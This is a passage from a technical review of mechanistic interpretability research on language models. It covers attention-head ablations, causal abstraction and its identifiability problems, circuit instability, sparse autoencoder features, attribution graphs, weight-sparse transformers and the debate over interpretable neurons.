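In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores are still related, because function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads. Ablating many induction heads therefore also removes some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models with more than 1 billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

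Part of this contrast comes from how the heads were selected. The patching score measures a head's effect on learning from examples, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt reduced the circularity by testing on tasks not used for scoring. They disagree with Olsson and colleagues mostly because the two groups measured success differently. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

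Some function-vector heads may also begin as induction heads. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no induction head had first been a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models learn the function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

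Opiełka and colleagues compared the patching score with a measure of what heads represent. A head scores high on this measure if its outputs are similar whenever two prompts involve the same relation, such as antonyms, regardless of language or question format. In Llama 3.1 70B, only six of the top 100 heads on this measure were also in the top 100 by patching, and about two would be expected by chance. Adding up the outputs of the heads that represent the relation gives a "concept vector". On the "salty" prompt, concept vectors from all three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points. They had little effect on prompts without examples, so they seem to strengthen a task that is already present rather than start one.

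In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) added a third ranking, based on how closely a head's outputs resemble human brain recordings from the same pattern-completion task. In 17 models, they removed heads in the order of each ranking and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads.

| Ranking | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
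|---|---|---|
| Effect when patched | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Consistent representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Resemblance to brain recordings | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The middle row can be consistent with Opiełka and colleagues' finding that patching rarely selects the heads that represent a relation, because the two experiments differ. Patching inserts one head's output into a prompt that lacks the task, while Pinier and colleagues zeroed hundreds of heads together on intact prompts. A head that strengthens a task already in the prompt could matter in the second experiment and have no effect in the first. The 20.7 points also do not show that the model used the heads' representation of the pattern, because Pinier and colleagues used zero ablations.

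## Whether interventions can single out one explanation

If one of Quirke's transfers had succeeded, the natural conclusion would have been that the head carries the operation. That conclusion would rest on an argument with two premises:

1. We intervened on a part of the model.
2. The behaviour changed in the way our description predicts.
3. Therefore, the model works as we describe.

The argument also needs the premise that no rival explanation predicts the same change. Each of Quirke's controls tested one rival, such as the explanation that the patch moves general context. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, sum up the gap as "Validation is not identification". Validation shows that a result agrees with a description, while identification requires a reason to think that the rivals would not have produced that result. The conditions that supply this reason are called identification assumptions,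 and Lin and Liu found that papers seldom state them. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching: the patched components account for every causal path, the patch does not switch on a normally dormant path, and the measure reflects the property of interest.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes a description precise enough to test against rivals. Researchers write the description as an algorithm with named intermediate variables and map the network's activations to those variables. They then perform interchange interventions, which replace a variable in the algorithm with its value on another input and the matching activations in the network with their values on that same input. The network swap is a form of activation patching. If the description is right, both outputs should change in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two outputs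 agree.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. On the input A A B C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". Suppose we think certain activations record whether the first pair matches. To test this, we overwrite them with their values from another input and look at the new answer.

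| What the activations hold | Answer after a swap from D E F F | Answer after a swap from D D F F |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair matches | Yes | No |
| The first item | Yes | Yes |
| The other input's final answer | No | Yes |

The first swap makes "the first pair matches" false, so neither pair matches and the answer should change to "yes". But if the activations hold the first item, the swap replaces A with D, which also breaks the match and gives "yes". This swap alone therefore can't rule out the hypothesis in the second row, but the swap from D D F F separates the two. High interchange accuracy counts against a rival hypothesis only if the test includes swaps for which the rival predicts a different answer.

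### Searching for the mapping

A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers usually have to search for the mapping. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions to assign to each variable.
2. Rotate the layer's activations, so that each new axis is a combination of neurons.
3. Run the network on two inputs, swap the chosen coordinates from one run into the other, rotate back and let the later layers run.
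4. Compute what the algorithm would answer after the matching swap.
5. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation until the network's answers agree with the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Measure the interchange accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

When the variable takes up a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

new activation = base + (v · source − v · base) v

where "source" is the activation from the other input. The search rewards any direction that produces the right answers, whether or not the network normally uses it.

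### A pathway the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how this can go wrong in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

In a normal run, only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is always 0. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that combines the first two units, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the patch had overwritten the third unit. This happens because the first unit differs between the two inputs and the second affects the output when it isn't 0.

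The same thing can happen in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used pairs of name-task prompts with the names in opposite orders to search for a direction that carries the position signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. They searched in the residual stream after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through, and in the hidden layer of the layer-8 MLP, which seems to play no part in the task. The hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and the MLP's output has 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions cannot affect anything later.

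In the table, a 100% fall means that the model no longer prefers the right name on average, and a larger fall means that it prefers the wrong one.

| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in it, found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
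| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in it, found by the search | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without the part the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

If the MLP direction normally carried the signal, patching the whole hidden layer should also move the signal, and dropping the inert part of the direction should make little difference. Both predictions hold for the residual stream but fail for the MLP. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test prompts used new names, objects, places and templates. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

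The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two parts that both carry the signal and normally cancel out, so that patching one direction disturbs the balance while patching the whole layer does not. Makelov and colleagues could not rule this out, but they think it unlikely because, by their argument, almost any MLP between two communicating components should have a direction like this, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained cancelling signals.

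### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and view these directions as simply facts about how networks represent information. They make three objections to the evidence.

Wu and colleagues apply the test of dropping the inert part to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. The output rises only from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so a good explanation seems to fail the test. However, this happens only if the remaining direction is left at its reduced length. The original code rescales it to length 1, and the patch then changes the hidden units to (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but expect it to strengthen their objection. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled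 test, because only one direction in this tiny hidden layer affects the output, so the toy network cannot show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues also read the 4.2% rate of changed answers as a failure to find anything. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial. For example, the logit difference halves if the probability of the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. But Makelov and colleagues had argued that when several components share a signal, one of them can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. When they searched for the position signal in L8H6 alone, the interchange accuracy was 0%, and adding L8H10 raised it to less than 20%, although Wang and colleagues had identified both as S-inhibition heads. Low accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a component carries no part of a signal.

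The third objection concerns an experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues fitted a new direction to each pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, like the last hypothesis in the four-item example, and it would probably not work for other facts. This is a good objection to the factual experiment, but it does not affect the name task.

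None of the three objections explains why patching the whole MLP has no effect in the intended direction on the name task. That contrast remains the best reason to think the model does not normally use the MLP direction.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Alignment search uses rotations, so it assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that, if the mapping can be any reversible function within each layer, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it, under four further conditions:

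- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different activations to different inputs.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Because the activations identify the input exactly, a complex enough mapping can encode the algorithm's answer after every swap and convert it into an activation that makes the network give that answer. The mapping then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

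Sutter and colleagues tested whether such mappings can be found in practice by training small reversible networks to serve as the mappings. On the four-item task, when the mappings were rotations, the pair comparisons seemed less accessible in the last of the three layers than in the earlier ones. With the more flexible reversible networks, this difference disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

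They then tested Pythia models on the name task, with an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the order of the names. Pythia-410M starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer mapping gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy at every stage, even before training, when the weights were random. This result goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

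The flexible mappings had low accuracy on test prompts containing names that had not appeared during the search, so they had partly memorised the names used in the search.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even without a flexible mapping, several explanations can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The network was small enough, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, that they could check every possible circuit.

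Eighty-five circuits in the network gave the right answers on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates in 536 ways that were consistent with the activations. Mapping two XOR algorithms onto the network gave 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates. Keeping only the sparsest circuits still left more than one.

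These networks are an extreme case. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few swaps for which rival explanations could predict different results. The circuit test also checks only whether a circuit gives the right answers, not whether it is complete. A language model has far more inputs to test, but also far more possible circuits. Nobody can list them all, so we don't know how many would pass equally strict tests.

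### Circuits that change with the sample

XOR has so few inputs that more data would not settle the choice between explanations. Language model researchers have a further problem, because they estimate a circuit from a limited sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much the result depends on that sample.

In GPT-2 small, when each connection's effect was measured exactly on each prompt, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. When the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If a search keeps only the connections whose average effect is above some cutoff, small differences in these averages can produce different circuits.

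To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of ten connections each, with seven in common, would score 7/13, or 0.54. They reran the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and averaged the results over three models and three tasks.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 |
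| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Oddly, resampling one dataset changed the circuit more than drawing a new one did. This may be partly because resampling repeats some prompts and omits others, so each resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts.

The settings of the search mattered even more. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, two versions of the search produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the later-year task. The circuits were about equally good, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, but they shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of the low overlap, which would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one.

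The low overlaps on the name task in the same model are less informative. Those circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they are better described as the results of failed searches than as rival explanations.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which means that several explanations would remain even with unlimited data. Circuits may be unstable because of non-identifiability, but also because of small samples or poor approximations, both of which researchers can improve. Méloux and colleagues provisionally suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

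### A dispute over permutations

Two research groups explained the same kind of network differently. The network has one hidden layer and receives two permutations, or reorderings, of five items. Its task is to output which of the 120 possible permutations has the same effect as applying the first and then the second.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix ρ, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with every candidate answer. For inputs a and b, the score of candidate c is

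score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The right answer gets the highest score. Scores from just two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. When they kept only this part of the logits, the loss on test examples fell by 70%, so the rest seemed to be mostly noise.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and concluded that the neurons do something else. In their account, a neuron helps check one fact about the result, such as whether the item in place 1 ends up in place 5:

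1. One permutation moves the item in place 1 to some intermediate place, and the neuron receives a number for that place, such as +2.
2. The other permutation moves an item from some intermediate place to place 5, and the neuron receives a number for that place too, such as −2.
3. If the two intermediate places are the same, the numbers cancel. Otherwise, the sum is positive or negative.
4. The neuron outputs positive sums and turns negative ones into 0, so a second neuron with the signs reversed covers the remaining cases.

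The 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place together identify the permutation. Stander and colleagues found the pattern by looking at what each neuron receives before negative values become 0. For almost every neuron, these inputs took only a few values, which corresponded to sets of permutations called cosets, such as all those that move place 1 to place 5.

The logits could not settle the matter. We can write a permutation as a five-by-five matrix in which each entry records whether the item in one place ends up in another. Apart from a constant, the main family of matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found is equivalent to these matrices. The trace then counts the places where a candidate agrees with the right answer. A network that checked the 25 facts separately and penalised a candidate for each mismatch would rank the candidates in much the same way. Chughtai and colleagues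 also extracted the product matrix from the hidden layer, but its entries correspond to the facts that Stander and colleagues describe, so this does not clearly favour either account.

Stander and colleagues report that working out why the two interpretations differed took extensive effort. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that Wilson Wu and colleagues brought the two accounts into a single framework in 2025 and showed that both were partly correct. Lan and colleagues argue that the original results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

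### Narrowing the choice

Researchers can respond to these problems by restricting the mapping. If independent evidence suggests that a model stores a variable along a straight direction, allowing only rotations excludes the trivial fits that Sutter and colleagues constructed. But the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 was also straight, and Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may add something that the model lacks. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model gives a baseline, much as random labels do for probes. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where a direction is less likely to depend on a pathway that the model normally bypasses.

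Testing on new inputs is also useful, since it exposed the mappings that had memorised names. But the MLP direction still had its effect on sentences with new names and templates. A different intervention, patching the whole hidden layer, revealed the problem with this direction because the two explanations predicted different results for it.

Researchers can also accept more than one description. Some descriptions are compatible because they describe the same process at different levels of detail. In the four-item task, "compare each pair, then compare the results" only adds a step to "compare the first pair, then work out the answer". Others conflict, and Méloux and colleagues point out that whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A direction that reliably changes the answer is enough to steer a model, even if the model never uses that direction. Predicting what the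 model will do on untested inputs is harder, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on those inputs.

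## Claims about features, neurons and attribution graphs

The architecture determines which weights belong to an attention head. But many published claims are about units that researchers first have to construct, such as a direction in the residual stream. Researchers must then show both that the unit does what its label describes and that the original model uses it.

| Unit | How researchers obtain it | Typical intervention |
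|---|---|---|
| Feature | Train a second network to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions | Strengthen or remove one direction |
| Node in an attribution graph | Train a readable substitute for the model's MLPs | Change a feature in the original model and compare the effects with the graph |
| Node in a weight-sparse model | Train a new model with most weights set to zero | Ablate everything outside a circuit, or the circuit itself |
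| Ordinary neuron | Take it from the model as it is | Switch the neuron off or simulate its activity |

### Superposition

MLP neurons also have fixed boundaries, and early researchers tried to interpret them directly. They found that many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, and called such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

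The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. *The Story So Far* illustrates this with a code in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 looks polysemantic because it fires for both "cat" and "chair", but each pair has one meaning. If any two of these concepts occur together, all three neurons fire, so it is impossible to tell which two are present. Superposition therefore works best when only a few concepts are present at once.

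### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Sparse autoencoders rely on the same assumption. They convert an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, then rebuild it from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ makes most entries of f zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the second penalises using too many features. Neither term depends on what later layers do with the activation. A feature is therefore a convenient way to describe an activation, and researchers need an intervention to show that it has a function.

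Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, then steer the model by raising or lowering the feature's strength. In 2023, Anthropic researchers used autoencoders on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found features including one for "God". A year later they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. According to *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a commentary on that work, these features respond to the same concept across languages and in both text and images. In the best-known steering result, which gave the commentary its title, the model claimed to be the bridge after the researchers raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature far above its normal level.

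This is good evidence that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge. As with Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction in GPT-2 small, it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction, especially because strong steering produces activations that later layers seldom receive. Removing a feature on prompts where it is active at its normal strength is a better test of whether the model normally uses it.

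The label may also describe only part of what a feature does. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that descriptions based on activating texts often fail to capture a feature's effect on the output. They propose adding descriptions based on the tokens the feature makes more probable.

### Features depend on the size of the dictionary

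The researcher chooses an autoencoder's dictionary size, which is the number of features it has. If features were the model's own units, a large enough dictionary should contain all of them, and a larger one should add nothing new. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

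They first looked for features in a larger dictionary that the smaller one lacked. They counted a GPT-2 feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no match in the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and the closest feature in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3.

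The cutoff is a rule of thumb, so they checked it by "stitching", which means inserting a feature from one dictionary into another. Adding features below the cutoff tended to improve the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so these features contained information it had missed. Adding features above the cutoff tended to worsen reconstructions, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice.

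Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Suppose a small dictionary has three features for colours and three for shapes, so it needs two active features to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active feature. Training penalises active features, so it favours the combined ones. The larger dictionary looks more detailed but contains no new information.

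Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one of their larger dictionaries. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. An "Albert Einstein" feature split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The split is incomplete, however, because the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

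These experiments measure how well a dictionary rebuilds activations, not whether GPT-2 small uses "Einstein" or its parts. But they show that the claim "the model has a feature for X" is incomplete unless it names the dictionary in which researchers found the feature. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

A readable feature is not even evidence that the model has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that autoencoders, probes and some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Claims about features therefore need an untrained copy of the model as a baseline, just as alignment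 searches do.

Some researchers have since lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from reverse-engineering whole models to working directly on practical safety problems. Autoencoders remain common, and most interpretability tools in late 2026 still rely on learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words.

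### Attribution graphs

Labels for single features do not explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for part of the model to trace the steps in between. Their group at Anthropic studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was one of the company's commercial models at the time.

In the substitute model, a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs the activation it reads. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

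With its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so this is a fairly demanding test, but the substitute is still not accurate enough to stand in for the model. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, its normalisation factors and every error the transcoder makes.
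2. Run the substitute with the recorded attention weights and normalisation factors, and add the errors back in.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Remove the features and connections with little influence on the answer.

The result is an attribution graph. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

A = a_s · w

where a_s is how active s is and w is the total weight of the direct paths from s to t. A feature with an activation of 2 and a path weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. Because attention and normalisation are fixed, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input.

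The corrected substitute always gives the original model's output on that prompt, because step 2 adds back whatever the substitute missed. This match is therefore no evidence that the two work the same way, so Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

One test used the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In the graph, some features compute the last digit of the sum while others estimate its size. Ameisen and colleagues set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their normal activation, and Haiku's answer changed from 95 to 98. The features for approximate size were mostly unaffected, and the new last digit is what adding the 9 to itself would give. But suppressing the 9 gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92 because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The experiment is better evidence for two partly separate pathways than for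 any exact account of how the last digit is computed.

The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of actual ablations. Making the same change in the corrected substitute and in the original model produced effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew considerably over subsequent layers, so a graph is more reliable for single steps than for long chains.

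The method has several other limits:

- The graphs show what information heads move but not why the heads attend where they do. In the graph for completing the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence, perhaps because it acts mainly through attention. The interventions keep the attention weights fixed too, so they cannot reveal what the graph misses. Kamath and colleagues' method of explaining attention through pairs of features addresses this gap.
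- A cross-layer feature can skip steps that the model takes. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but may misrepresent the model.
- Researchers group related features by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain.
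- In some experiments, they chose the range of layers for each intervention that had the largest effect on the answer. These results show that an effect is possible but may exaggerate its usual size.

Outsiders cannot repeat the interventions on Haiku because its weights are private, but they can apply the method to open models. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for a mechanism that earlier research had explained, so the graph can be checked against independent findings.

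### Models trained to be sparse

A substitute may not work like the original, so another approach is to train a model that is easy to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and it is harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

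They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they mean-ablated everything else, replacing each activation with its average over the training text. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

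Keeping only the circuit and removing the rest of the model tests whether the circuit is sufficient. Gao and colleagues also removed the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, and performance fell severely. Together, these results rule out a circuit that contains only one of two interchangeable parts, because the other part would have kept the model working. A backup outside the circuit that restores only some of the performance could still go undetected.

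The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 nodes, which are individual neurons or channels, and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as a key, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as a value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

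A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and it led to a more surprising prediction, that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head compares the average with a cutoff to detect a list within a list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cutoff is 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and we would expect the model to wrongly close only one.

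Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake on long lists. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a simple list. These errors are stronger evidence than the ablations, because the description predicted them on inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake, which suggests, but does not establish, that they use a similar method.

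They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These are steering results, so they don't establish whether the ordinary model normally computes the answer in the same steps as the sparse one.

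Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In the most complex one, which tracks the type of a variable, the nodes were only partly interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so this approach cannot produce an interpretable version of a leading model. The team released its models and circuits, so anyone can repeat the ablations.

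A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model.

### The case for ordinary neurons

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on ordinary neurons too early. The essay, which Cammarata calls a "working hypothesis", makes one argument about old image models and another about current language models.

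The first argument concerns the evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does this. If so, this circuit is not an example of superposition, because the network does not use any car information held in the dog neurons.

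He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. This is good evidence that architecture affects how easy neurons are to interpret, but less direct evidence about why the original's neurons were hard to interpret, since the retrained network is a different one.

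Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He notes that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. A 2023 OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model, weaker tools and another definition, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

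The second choice matters because he thinks most of a neuron's seemingly unrelated functions developed from one another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A reader who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, while one who had followed its training might say it had a single function with offshoots.

The essay attracted wide attention and sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the response, drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers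 understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a label for every neuron would not explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing a possible acquisition of Goodfire or a partnership with it.

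Linda Linsefors (2026) would keep part of the older view. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, she argues that models compress concepts in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The relative sizes make this plausible, since GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons that all write into a residual stream of 768 numbers. If she is right, researchers could interpret neurons directly but would still need something like an autoencoder for the stream.

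### Goodfire's measurements

The technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

They first kept only the strongest 7.8% of the expert neurons' activations on each token and set the others to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. This ablation of the weak activations supports the claim that most of the neurons' effect comes from strong ones, but it does not show that the strong ones are easy to describe.

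To find out what a neuron does, the study traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The study includes random directions as a baseline, which is important because automatic labels can look convincing even for random directions, as Cho and colleagues warned about attention heads.

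AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Tigges and colleagues used four measures to evaluate the descriptions.

| Measure | What someone with the description has to do | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | The description distinguishes the neuron's usual texts from others |
| Mode classification | Identify which of the neuron's modes is at work | The description separates the neuron's different jobs |
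| Simulation | Predict the activation at each token, which then replaces the real one | The predictions are accurate enough to preserve some of the neuron's effect |
| Input synthesis | Write new text that activates the neuron strongly | The description includes something that makes the neuron fire |

Detection was 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text. That is an easy comparison, because even a description as broad as "American states" might distinguish a Colorado neuron's passages from random ones. Comparing them with passages about Utah would be a harder test.

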